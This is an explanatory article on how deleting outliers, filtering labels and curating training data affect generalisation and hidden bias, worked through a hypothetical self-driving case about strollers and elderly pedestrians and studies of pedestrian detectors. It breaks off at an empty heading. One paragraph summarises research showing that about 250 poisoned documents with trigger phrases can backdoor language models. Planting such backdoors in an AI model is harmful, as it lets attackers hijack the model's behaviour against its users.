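# Removing outliers and curating training data: when it improves generalisation and when it introduces hidden bias

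## What are outliers, confounding features and bias in training data?

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Each training example is an input, such as a photograph or a row of figures about a loan applicant, usually with a label that gives the right answer. A training procedure uses many such examples to produce a model, which then gives answers for inputs outside the training set. Generalisation is how well the model does on those inputs.

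People who build models usually curate their training data, which means they deliberately choose what it contains. They remove broken records, correct labels, drop columns and look for more examples of whatever is scarce. Removing faulty examples can improve generalisation, but it can also remove correct examples of rare events. The model then gets worse at handling those events, while its overall score hardly changes.

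### How a model is fitted

Training is a search for the function that best matches the examples. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, set it out in its plainest form. Each example i has features xᵢ (the measured properties of the input) and a label yᵢ. The loss is a number for how far the function's answers lie from the labels, and the procedure looks within a chosen family of functions for the one with the smallest loss. With squared errors, the loss is

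L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Dividing by the number of examples turns this total into an average and does not change which function comes out best.

Every example counts equally in the average loss, so a kind of case that makes up 98% of the data supplies 98% of the terms. Suppose a change to the function lowers the loss by 0.01 on each of 980 common cases and raises it by 0.4 on each of 20 rare ones. The common cases reduce the total by 9.8 and the rare ones increase it by 8, so training favours the change. When errors are squared, however, an example missed by 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred examples missed by 1. A single extreme value can therefore pull the whole fit towards itself, which is the classical reason for removing outliers.

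The formula has no term for why a feature predicts the label. If using the feature lowers the loss, the fitted function will tend to use it. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a case of this in a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input is a string of d entries, all +1 or −1. The true label depends on the first two entries (it is +1 when they differ). The third entry matches the label in most cases (the majority) and differs from it in a small share λ (the minority), so a rule that copies the third entry is right on the whole majority and wrong on the whole minority. They proved that if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer, ordinary training ends up at that rule, with accuracy tending to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn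 the true rule if the third entry carried no information. For a fixed λ they have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too but keeps the shortcut.

### Three ways of flagging an outlier

NIST's *What are outliers in the data?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines an outlier as an observation that "lies an abnormal distance from other values". The analyst decides what counts as abnormal, in practice by using one of a few standard rules. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues applied three of these rules to census, credit and medical records.

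The simplest rule flags a value x that lies more than three standard deviations from the mean of its column:

|x − mean| > 3 × SD

Another uses the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values below which 25% and 75% of the data fall. Their difference is the interquartile range, IQR, and the rule flags x if

x < Q1 − 1.5 × IQR or x > Q3 + 1.5 × IQR

NIST works through an example of 90 numbers that run from 30 to 1,441. The quartiles are 429.75 and 742.25, so the IQR is 312.5 and the limits are −39 and 1,211. Only 1,441 falls outside. The three-standard-deviation rule also flags only 1,441, since the mean is about 576 and the standard deviation about 238, which puts the upper limit near 1,289. The two rules can easily disagree on other data, because an extreme value inflates the mean and standard deviation that set its limit but barely moves the quartiles. In a set of ten or fewer values, none can lie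 three standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is. With a lot of data, the three-standard-deviation rule flags values even when none are errors. It flags about 2,700 in a million values from a perfect bell curve.

An isolation forest works on whole rows instead of single columns. The algorithm picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this on each piece until every example sits alone. An example far from the others needs few cuts. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, give the score of an example among n as

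S = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

where E[h] is the average number of cuts over many random repetitions and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The term c(n) is roughly the number of cuts a typical example takes. For 256 examples it is about 10.2, so an example that stands alone after three cuts scores 0.82 and a typical one scores 0.5. Someone still has to choose the cutoff. Guha and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of the rows, and at that setting the forest flags about 1% of a spotless dataset as well.

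The choice of detector can affect which group is wrongly flagged more often. Ding and colleagues simulated two groups of 1,000 people with the same rate of true outliers, then deleted members of one group at random. An isolation forest flagged the smaller group too often, because its random cuts quickly isolate points in sparse regions. A detector that compares each point only with its nearest neighbours raised more false alarms in the intact group.

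### What a flag can mean

Flagging an example as an outlier does not explain why it is far from the others. It may contain a measurement error, where an instrument or typist recorded the wrong value, such as an age of 530. Or it may be a rare case, where the value is correct but uncommon, such as a very high income. NIST advises finding out why a value appeared, and whether similar values are likely to keep appearing, before considering removing it.

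A label error is harder to catch with these rules, because the input can look ordinary while the recorded label is wrong. The usual method compares the recorded label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that example, and flags the example if the model gives a much higher probability to another label. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten well-known test sets and had five crowd workers look at each flagged item they checked. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches. But only 51% of the flagged items they checked were errors. The false alarms included unusual pictures with correct labels, such as a sewing machine cropped to a small part and an airplane photographed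 from inside the cockpit.

Some datasets have error rates far above 3.3%. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found annotation errors in about 42% of the items it examined from two collections that pair English sentences with formal logic, and language models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers. The errors are also systematic, so they don't average out. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong labels in tests of language models to mechanical labelling rules and mistakes copied from older datasets, and also found questions with no single defensible answer. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a similar problem, because a single label on a photograph of two objects is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) re-examined ImageNet's validation images from scratch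 and found that one label per picture makes sense for only some of them.

Finally, somebody may have planted the example to change what the model does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), just 250 malicious documents compromised language models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This is probably consistent with the rule that frequent cases dominate. Such documents typically tie an unwanted behaviour to an odd trigger phrase, and if the phrase never appears in the clean text, the model doesn't learn a different response to it from that text.

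### Confounding features

A confounding feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Hellström and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every picture of a snowmobile also contains snow. A model can identify these snowmobiles by detecting snow, but that method fails on a picture of one in a showroom. Most papers call such features "spurious" and the features that do determine the answer "core". (In statistics, "confounder" usually has a narrower meaning, a variable that influences both of two others.) *DDB* (2025) uses the example of celebrity portraits sorted into blond and not blond. Hair colour is the core feature, while gender and hair length correlate with the label only because of which people are in the collection. Spurious features also occur in text. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*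 (Khani and Liang, 2020) mentions comment filters that give "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" different toxicity scores.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset to study this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, and many later papers use it. It consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. In its training set of 4,795 images, 56 show a waterbird on land. Those 56 are correct examples, but a filter that removed them as outliers would delete 1.2% of the data and leave every remaining waterbird in front of water.

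### Three meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias belongs to an estimate. *How to Shift Bias* defines it as the difference between the expected value of an estimator and the thing it estimates:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

Deleting the value 1,441 from the 90 numbers above lowers their mean from 576 to 566. If values like that are genuine, an analyst who deletes them from every sample will report too low a mean on average, and collecting more samples will not correct the error.

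In public debate the word usually means that a model treats some people worse than others. One exact version, among several that Hellström and colleagues collect, calls a model unbiased if its error rate is the same in both groups:

P(wrong | group A) = P(wrong | group B)

Other versions cover only wrongful refusals or only wrongful approvals. Some of the conditions conflict, so no model can meet them all at once. The term "unbiased" is therefore vague unless the writer specifies the condition.

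Inductive bias, by contrast, is a learning method's preference for some functions over others, for instance straight lines over wiggly curves. Every model needs it, because infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset perfectly and most of them are useless on new cases. The network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed has such a bias, since it learns to use the single entry before the combination of two.

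Deleting examples changes how often each kind of case appears in the training data, and the model fits the new frequencies. Where few examples remain, the method's inductive bias determines what the model predicts. Error rates can then differ between groups. Skew, a more neutral word for the outcome, means a systematic difference between the data kept and the cases the model will meet, or between the model's errors on different groups.

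### What a curator can change

It helps to write the average with a weight wᵢ for each example, where every weight starts at 1 and ℓ is the loss on a single example:

average loss = Σ wᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Each operation open to a curator alters a different part of this expression.

| Operation | What changes in the average |
|---|---|
| Delete examples | Their terms vanish, and every remaining example counts for slightly more |
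| Delete or mask a feature | All the terms stay, but the function can no longer read that part of xᵢ |
| Relabel | yᵢ changes, so the same input now pulls the fit towards another answer |
| Reweight | wᵢ changes, while inputs and labels stay as they were |
| Balance | Examples or weights change until a feature no longer predicts the label |
| Add examples | New terms enter, and every old example counts for slightly less |

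Filtering and pruning both delete examples. Filtering removes every example that fails a rule or gets a poor score from a classifier, while pruning ranks the examples and keeps only some of them. Automated cleaning often overwrites values instead. Guha and colleagues replaced outlying numbers with the column's mean, median or most common value, and flipped suspect labels. The row still counts towards the average, but if the outlying number was genuine, the row no longer matches the person it came from.

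Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 20 of which belong to a rare group. Deleting ten of the 20 cuts the group's share from 2% to 1%. Giving each of the 20 a weight of five instead raises the share to 9.3%. Adding 80 new examples from the group has the same effect on its share, but also adds variety, which reweighting does not.

### Why average accuracy can hide a loss

Average accuracy has the same structure as average loss. It is the sum of each group's accuracy multiplied by that group's share of the test set. Suppose pedestrians over 75 are 2% of the test set of a driving system, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%:

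0.02 × (90 − 50) = 0.8 percentage points

A gain of just over 0.8 points on everyone else cancels it. Worst-group accuracy avoids this because it is measured only on the group where the model does worst.

Average accuracy can be much higher than accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks in the ordinary way, by minimising average loss, and got 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On the celebrity portraits, they got 94.8% and 41.1%. The gap didn't show up in the training set, where each network classified at least 99.9% of even its worst group correctly, presumably by memorisation. They also tried minimising the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. With a strong penalty on large parameters, this method reached 96.6% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.6% on the worst group, while minimising average loss with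 the same kind of penalty reached 95.7% and 21.3%.

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to first define the groups and label which test cases belong to each. The measure is also noisy when a group is small. If pedestrians make up 2% of a 1,000-item test set, there are only 20 of them, and one more mistake lowers the group's accuracy by five percentage points.

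## What does the case of the stroller and the elderly pedestrian show?

In this hypothetical case, a car learns to drive near pedestrians from recordings of human drivers. Some recordings show an adult pushing a stroller, and a few show an elderly person walking alone. The car's makers leave some recordings out of the training set. Depending on which ones they leave out, the car becomes safer or more dangerous for elderly pedestrians.

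This case is a thought experiment with invented numbers. The makers delete scenes with strollers in one version, human choices about whom to hit in another, and the records of unusually slow walkers in the third.

### Deleting the stroller scenes

The training set has 1,000 scenes. An adult with a stroller is crossing in 400 of them, and a pedestrian without a stroller is crossing in 50. The driver brakes in all 450. In the other 550, the road is clear and the driver keeps going.

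The rule "brake for people" is right in all 1,000 scenes. The rule "brake for strollers" is right in 950, an error rate of only 5%. But the 50 errors are the scenes where somebody crosses without a stroller, so a car that follows this rule would not brake for any elderly person walking alone.

A network can learn the stroller rule even though "brake for people" makes the fewest errors, because networks often learn the easiest feature first, as LaBonte and Muthukumar's did. Strollers are easier to learn because they look alike, while people differ in height, clothing and posture, and parked cars hide parts of them. Once a network brakes for strollers, most of its remaining loss comes from the other 50 braking scenes, and it can remove that loss by memorising them. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) describes a similar risk with crosswalks. If every pedestrian in the training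 examples is on a crosswalk, the system may learn to recognise the crosswalk instead of the person.

Now the makers delete all 400 stroller scenes. In the remaining 600, a car following "brake for strollers" would never brake, so it would get all 50 braking scenes wrong. Of the two rules, only "brake for people" still fits. To fit the data, the network has to find something the 50 pedestrians have in common. If that is the human figure, the car will brake for elderly people too.

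But the deletion leaves the car with 50 examples of braking instead of 450, which is very few for learning what people look like at night or in the rain. A model that never brakes is now right in 92% of scenes, up from 55%, so it can get a good average score despite being useless. Strollers are also now unfamiliar to the car. An adult bent over a stroller, half hidden by its hood, may not look much like any of the 50 pedestrians, and a stroller that has rolled away from its owner shows no person at all.

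The makers could keep 50 of the stroller scenes instead, or keep everything and give each scene with a lone pedestrian a weight of eight.

| Training set | Braking scenes | Error rate of "brake for strollers" | Braking scenes it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenes | 450 | 5% | 11% |
| 50 stroller scenes kept | 100 | 7.7% | 50% |
| No stroller scenes | 50 | 8.3% | 100% |
| All scenes, lone pedestrians weighted by eight | 450 (counting as 800) | 29.6% | 50% (weighted) |

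If we keep 50 stroller scenes, the stroller rule misses half of the braking scenes, and the car can still learn from some strollers. Weighting greatly increases the training penalty for following the rule and keeps every scene. But it adds no variety, so new recordings of other people walking without strollers would probably help more than any of these options.

In every row of the table, a stroller still perfectly predicts that the driver brakes. A model can safely learn this, because a car should brake for a stroller. The harm comes from treating the absence of a stroller as a sign that the road is clear. Of the 600 scenes without a stroller, 550 (92%) are clear. Deleting stroller scenes doesn't change that proportion, but weighting lowers it to 58%.

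### Deleting choices between lives

In this version, the training set also contains dilemmas in which the car can't stop in time and must hit either a stroller or an elderly pedestrian, and a human has chosen which. Most people choose to save the stroller. A car trained on these choices would learn to steer towards the elderly person, so the makers delete the dilemmas and leave the car with its general rule of avoiding everyone.

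Anthony and De Freitas write in *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* that developers of autonomous vehicles (AVs) already work in a way close to that general rule. The cars learn to track everything around them and to slow down or swerve to avoid hitting anyone, they write. They also see no evidence that human drivers ever face a sudden choice between two deaths with no other way out.

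Surveys, however, contain millions of such choices. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, built a website where visitors judged scenes in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. Each session had 13 scenes, and in each scene the visitor picked one of two outcomes. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. For each trait, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared characters who had it than characters with the opposite trait, averaging over everything else that varied. For age the result was

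P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly) = 0.49

One side has to die in each scene, so if the two sides' probabilities of being saved add up to 1, a gap of 0.49 means that visitors saved the younger side about 75% of the time.

Awad and colleagues separately compared each kind of character with an ordinary adult. The baby in a stroller ranked highest, while the old man and the old woman ranked above only the dog, the criminal and the cat. The comparison by age used children, adults and elderly people but no strollers. The survey therefore gives good reason to think that most people would save the stroller, although neither result directly compares a baby in a stroller with an elderly person.

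The preference also varies by region. It was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. The behaviour of a car trained on such choices would depend on where its makers had collected them.

LaCroix recounts that three of the survey's authors later suggested a voting system that would automate ethical decisions by combining people's opinions. LaCroix objects that this only measures how well a decision matches average opinion, not whether it is right. The survey team wrote in its supplement that it did not endorse valuing some people above others.

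Germany has rejected the idea. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the transport minister, drew up 20 rules. Rule 9 bans any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interviewer asked commission member Christoph Lütge whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He answered that it should not decide by personal characteristics at all. The ban is now law for autonomous vehicles under the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), the German Road Traffic Act as amended up to November 2023, which says a car's accident-avoidance system must not weigh lives by personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering someone.

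Deleting the dilemmas also fits two of the commission's other rules. Under Rule 5, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. According to Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between two lives in a way that is beyond ethical question.

### Is leaving out the dilemmas neutral?

The deletion puts into practice the moral position that age should not count. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, point out that a car can treat lives equally by ignoring age or failing to detect it. They also argue that most people want this. They put a simplified version of the Moral Machine survey to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both lives equally. About 80% of the people given that option chose equal treatment of children and elderly people, while the answers of the rest matched the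 original survey's results.

In a reply published with the comment, Awad's team objected that the first two options mention killing and the third does not. One could just as well describe equal treatment as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately". When Bigman and Gray themselves tried a wording that mentioned killing, support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions, though large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. The reply also cited the slider settings of 585,531 visitors to the Moral Machine, most of whom favoured the young even though they could have put the age slider in the middle to value everyone equally. Public opinion therefore depends a good deal on how researchers ask. Equal treatment is defensible, and German law requires it, but makers who adopt it are still making a choice.

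The car will also respond in some way to a dilemma even if its training set contained none. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing over how much of the training data should show unavoidable accidents. One wants none, because such accidents are rare and training for them could make ordinary driving less safe, while the other wants a lot, because handling them correctly is so important. Basl and Behrends treat this as an ethical disagreement, since each answer puts different people at risk. They add that leaving accidents out could be the best way to save lives overall, even if the car then occasionally hits five people instead of one.

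Some developers add accidents to their training data instead of removing outliers. *When AIs must overcome the data*, an essay on bias in AI, notes that driving data contain very few accidents, so developers sometimes use simulators to generate more. They deliberately make the mixture differ from typical driving to put more weight on safety in bad conditions.

Even makers who want the car to treat both people equally can bias it by deleting the wrong scenes. Suppose the training set has 100 scenes of this type, and the human saved the stroller in 75 and the elderly person in 25. If the makers delete only the 75 scenes where they object to the choice, the 25 that remain all favour the elderly person, and the car may learn to steer towards strollers. The makers need to delete all 100 scenes, whichever way the human chose.

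The preference can also remain in scenes that contain no dilemma. Suppose drivers leave 2 metres when passing a stroller and 1.2 metres when passing an elderly person, and the car learns to copy them. If it then has to pass between the two with 1.6 metres of total clearance and keeps the same proportions, it will pass 1 metre from the stroller and 0.6 metres from the elderly person. The makers would only find this by checking ordinary driving for differences by age.

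### Deleting the slow walkers

Here the makers want the car to predict how long a pedestrian will take to cross. They record the walking speeds of 1,000 people. Of these, 950 are adults with a mean speed of 1.4 metres per second (m/s) and a standard deviation of 0.15 m/s. The other 50 are elderly, with a mean of 0.85 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s. Speeds in each group follow a bell curve, and every measurement is correct. But the makers worry about sensor faults, so they delete outliers without checking whose speeds they are.

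The figures for all 1,000 people together are

mean = 0.95 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 1.37

variance = 0.95 × 0.15² + 0.05 × 0.10² + 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.4 − 0.85)² ≈ 0.036

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.19 m/s. A cut at two standard deviations therefore keeps speeds between 0.99 and 1.75 m/s. The typical elderly person walks at 0.85 m/s, which is below that range. The table shows how many people each common rule would delete.

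| Rule | Speeds kept (m/s) | Elderly people deleted, of 50 | Other adults deleted, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations | 0.99 to 1.75 | about 46 | about 12 |
| Three standard deviations | 0.80 to 1.94 | about 16 | almost none |
| Quartiles and 1.5 × IQR | 0.96 to 1.82 | about 43 | about 4 |

The two-deviation cut deletes less than 6% of all the records, but 92% of those for elderly people and 1.3% of those for everyone else. If the makers then recalculate the limits and repeat the cut, the lower limit rises to about 1.1 m/s, which removes nearly all of the four remaining elderly people.

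The elderly people are at risk of being deleted because they are few as well as slow. If 200 of the 1,000 people were elderly, with the same speeds as before, the mean would fall to 1.29 m/s and the standard deviation would rise to 0.26 m/s. The lower limit would drop to about 0.77 m/s, and the two-deviation cut would delete only about a fifth of the elderly people.

After the cut, the average speed in the data is 1.40 m/s. For a road 10 metres wide, the car's forecast is

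10 / 1.40 ≈ 7 seconds

while the typical elderly person needs

10 / 0.85 ≈ 12 seconds

After the 7 seconds, that person has walked about 6 metres and is still in the road. A real car would keep tracking the pedestrian and could stop again, so a bad forecast may not cause a collision, but it leaves a smaller safety margin if something else goes wrong.

Even before the cut, the average of 7.3 seconds was a bad forecast for elderly people, and the deletion makes it hard for the makers to do better. With 50 elderly people in the data, a model could learn that pedestrians who look or move a certain way need about 12 seconds. The four who remain after the deletion give it almost nothing to learn from, and they are unusually fast for their age.

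Removing outliers also harms a more cautious design. Suppose the car ignores appearance and always allows enough time for all but the slowest 1% of the people in its data. With the full data it would wait about 13 seconds, which is enough for most elderly people. After the two-deviation cut it would wait about 9.5 seconds. If the makers clean their test data with the same rule, the test will hardly show the problem, because the slow walkers will be missing from the test data too.

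### How fast people really walk

The invented speed for ordinary adults is slightly high. *Outdoor Walking Speeds of Apparently Healthy Adults* (Murtagh, Mair and colleagues, 2020) combined 35 studies and found a usual pace of 1.31 m/s. *Validity of Linear and Nonlinear Measures of Gait Variability* gives a reference value of 1.37 m/s for people aged 20 to 40. The invented spread of 0.15 m/s is harder to check. *Reference value on daily living walking parameters among Japanese adults* (Obuchi, Kawai and Murakawa, 2020) found a standard deviation of only 0.10 m/s among 8,429 people whose phones tracked their walking, but measuring over daily life may smooth out differences between one crossing and the next.

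Measured walking speeds for elderly people depend heavily on who takes part and where. In *Crossing the road in time*, Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017) analysed 31,015 timed walks by people aged 60 and over in England. For people in the richest fifth who have never smoked and have no long-term illness or difficulty with daily tasks, their model predicts that speed falls from 1.00 m/s at age 60 to 0.90 at 80 for men, and from 0.97 to 0.80 for women. Predicted speeds for otherwise similar people in the poorest fifth are lower at every age, reaching 0.76 m/s for men and 0.66 for women at 80.

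People with limited mobility are slower still. *Why didn't the senior citizen cross the road?* (Western, Withall and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean walking speed of 0.77 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.19, among 1,110 people over 65 with limited mobility in Britain. The mean fell from 0.81 m/s at ages 65 to 74 to 0.73 m/s from age 85. Only 17 of the 1,110 reached 1.2 m/s, the speed typically assumed for pedestrian crossings in Britain and the United States. *Daily-Life Walking Characteristics of Older Adults* (Grønvik, Paraschiv-Ionescu and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of motion-sensor data from 1,289 people aged 70 and over in Norway. In everyday life, people with poorer physical function also walked more slowly, and women walked more slowly than men.

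People walked faster in studies at real crossings. Gates, Noyce and colleagues (2006) timed 1,947 crossings in Wisconsin and found that pedestrians over 65 averaged 3.81 feet per second, or 1.16 m/s. The difference may be partly because people hurry in front of traffic, and partly because the slowest people avoid busy roads.

The two-deviation cut gives different results when measured walking speeds replace the invented ones for the elderly group. With the mean and spread that Western and colleagues found, the cut deletes about 42 of the 50 elderly people. Among elderly pedestrians at the Wisconsin crossings, the slowest 15% walked at 0.92 m/s or less, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.23 m/s if speeds follow a bell curve. With those figures, the cut deletes about 17 of the 50 elderly people (34%) and 28 of the 950 others (3%). The invented speeds therefore exaggerate the harm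 to the elderly people a car would normally meet at a crossing, but the elderly group still loses a much larger share of its members than the rest.

The invented share of 5% is realistic for roadside data. A joint study by two American transport research programmes, TCRP/NCHRP, recorded 2,335 pedestrians aged 13 to 60 and only 106 over 60, about 4% of the total. Slow walkers can also be missing from the data before anyone removes outliers. Webb and colleagues obtained only 74% of the possible walking-speed measurements, because some participants were too unwell to do the test or had no safe place to do it. The missing people were poorer and had more difficulty with daily tasks, so they were probably slower. In the Norwegian study, people without usable sensor data were on average nearly five years older than the rest.

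### What separates the three versions

One difference is whether the trait the makers remove affects what the car should do. The car should brake for a pedestrian with or without a stroller, so it loses nothing by ignoring the stroller. Under the German rule, age has no bearing on whose life to protect, but walking speed determines how long the car has to wait.

The same trait can be relevant to one decision and not to another. If a car cannot detect age, it can't rank people by age in a dilemma, but it also can't use age as a clue that someone may need longer to cross. Using that clue does not seem to conflict with rule 9, which covers unavoidable accidents, and rule 5 calls for driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. But age is only a rough guide to walking speed. *Validity of Linear and Nonlinear Measures of Gait Variability* cites a group of very fit older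 people in Germany, averaging 79 years old, who walked at 1.30 m/s. A car would probably do better to measure a pedestrian's pace over the first few steps.

The other difference is whether the remaining data still cover the people concerned. Deleting the dilemmas removes no ordinary scenes of elderly people crossing the road, whereas the cut on walking speeds keeps only four elderly people out of 50. The benefit of deleting the stroller scenes is less certain than it looked, because it depends on who the 50 pedestrians without strollers are. If they are all young and walk upright at a brisk pace, the remaining scenes fit "brake for brisk, upright walkers" just as well as "brake for people". Deleting the stroller scenes would then remove one shortcut but leave another, and the car might still fail to brake for a stooped elderly person with a walking stick.

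## What happens when real driving data are selected or filtered?

Car makers train pedestrian detectors on street photographs in which annotators have drawn a box around each person. Annotators can easily agree on most boxes, but others contain only a head above a parked car, or a few dark pixels that one annotator takes for a person and another for a shadow. Deleting the doubtful boxes makes the data cleaner but leaves fewer examples of people who are hard to see.

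### Removing pedestrians that annotators cannot agree on

Scholz (2024), in *Garbage in, Garbage out*, tested this deletion on EuroCity Persons, a dataset of street scenes from European cities with about 24,000 training images and 110,000 boxes. Annotators looked at boxes from 6,000 of the images and answered "yes", "no" or "can't solve" when asked whether the object was a human being. A few answers can agree by luck, so the method adds one to the count of each answer before working out its share:

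expected share of "yes" = (1 + number of "yes" answers) / (3 + number of all answers)

Ten "yes" answers out of ten therefore give 11/13, or 85%, rather than 100%. A neural network learned to predict the answers from the picture and then estimated them for every box in the dataset. Scholz used these estimates to compute an ambiguity score, which is high when "yes" and "no" are evenly split or when many people would answer "can't solve". The highest score was about 0.83. Removing every box that scored 0.65 or more eliminated 8.6% of the training boxes, roughly 9,400.

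Scholz trained one detector on all the boxes and another on only the unambiguous ones, then ran both on the original test images. The percentages below are calculated from the counts.

| | All boxes | Ambiguous boxes removed |
|---|---|---|
| People found | 18,352 | 17,701 |
| People missed | 3,001 | 3,652 |
| False alarms | 2,929 | 1,982 |
| Recall (share of people found) | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| Precision (share of detections that are people) | 86.2% | 89.9% |
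| F1 | 86.1% | 86.3% |

F1 combines the two rows above it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The gains were bigger on the dataset's official test categories, which leave out some of the boxes. Precision rose by at least 5 percentage points in every category, and F1 rose by 2 points in the broadest one. The log-average miss rate, which averages the share of people missed at several fixed rates of false alarm, improved by only 0.003 in that category, which could be due to chance variation between training runs.

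This miss rate can improve even though the detector misses 651 more people, because it is measured with both detectors at the same rate of false alarms. The table instead counts detections at a single confidence cutoff, where the second detector reports fewer detections. Lowering the cutoff would recover some of the missed people but would also produce more false alarms. If the training data changed and the cutoff did not, the detector would miss 17% of the people in the test images instead of 14%.

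Deleting a box also leaves the person's pixels in the image. If training treats everything outside the boxes as background, it will penalise the detector for finding that person. A gentler option is to mark the area as one to ignore, so that detections there are neither rewarded nor penalised. Scholz did this with ambiguous people in the test images, arguing that a detector should not lose points over objects that humans cannot identify.

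That change to the test affected how the two detectors ranked. On the original test images, the detector trained without ambiguous boxes did worse in the category for partly hidden people. After Scholz set aside 15% of the test boxes as ambiguous, the same detector did better in that category too, although neither detector had changed. The argument for ignoring these boxes is reasonable if the aim is to compare detectors fairly. But even if annotators can't agree on a photograph of a person behind a parked van, that person may still step into the road.

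Nearly 90% of the boxes with the highest ambiguity scores were tagged as showing a partly hidden person. Filtering out doubtful labels would therefore largely remove partly hidden pedestrians. This is safe only if the remaining boxes still represent the pedestrians a car will meet, and checking that requires knowing what kind of pedestrian the filter removes.

Scholz's earlier experiment, on the 6,000 images alone, is less favourable to cleaning. A commercial supplier had relabelled these images, and Scholz trained detectors on the supplier's raw labels and on three cleaned versions of them. The raw labels gave the best log-average miss rate in every category. Scholz suggests that the training set was too small, the training too short and the test labels too ambiguous for the benefits of cleaning to appear. These explanations are plausible, but they also limit what can be concluded from the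 later gain of 0.003.

### Adding the people who were left out

Curators can also add boxes. Scholz added riders and distant groups of people to the full training set, then removed only the most ambiguous boxes, leaving about 27,000 more than in the original. Recall rose in every test category, most for partly hidden people, while precision fell by 1 to almost 5 points. Adding doubtful and unusual examples therefore had the opposite effect to deleting them. A manufacturer that worries more about hitting someone than about braking unnecessarily might prefer the larger set.

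Some boxes are missing simply by mistake. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) compared a dataset's original annotations with checked ones and found 42 fairly large, obvious pedestrians without a box, along with smaller and less certain cases. An unlabelled person in a training image usually counts as background, which teaches the detector the wrong answer. Deleting outlying boxes can't fix this error, because the person has no box. The search for unlabelled people relies on object detectors to propose candidates, so it can't find anyone those detectors miss.

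### Which pedestrians do detectors miss?

Scholz's test categories are sizes and degrees of concealment, which do not show whether the losses fall on particular groups of people. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) labelled 20,115 pedestrians in four sets of street images as adults or children and ran eight existing detectors on the images. On average the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults, and each detector missed children significantly more often.

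Only 591 of the 20,115 were children, or 2.9%, so their results barely affect the overall miss rate:

0.971 × 23.75% + 0.029 × 43.89% ≈ 24.3%

If the detectors had missed every single child, the overall figure would still have been only 26%.

Choosing a better detector reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Cascade R-CNN, one of the best of the eight detectors, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children. PRNet, the worst, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children. Cascade R-CNN missed far fewer children, but it was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet.

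Skin tone made no significant difference to detection on average. Among 3,513 pedestrians in an American dataset, the detectors missed 30.15% of light-skinned people and 29.71% of dark-skinned people. Three detectors had a significant gap, and all three missed light-skinned people more often. Detectors missed about 17% of both women and men by day, but at night they missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men.

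None of this proves that curation caused the gap between children and adults. Li and colleagues suggest that size explains at least part of it, since a child usually fills fewer pixels. A shortage of children in the training images may also contribute. They tested finished detectors without changing the training data, so they couldn't separate the two causes. Retraining the same detectors on images with more children and measuring the gap again would help separate them.

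They had also filtered their test data. They labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, because annotators cannot reliably judge the age of a blurry figure. They also left fog and snow out of their weather comparison for lack of images. Many of the hardest cases are therefore missing, and the gap in those cases could be larger or smaller than the one reported. The only age labels were "child" and "adult", so the study cannot show whether detectors miss elderly people more often. It also has no separate figures for wheelchair users or adults with strollers.

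### People who move in unexpected ways

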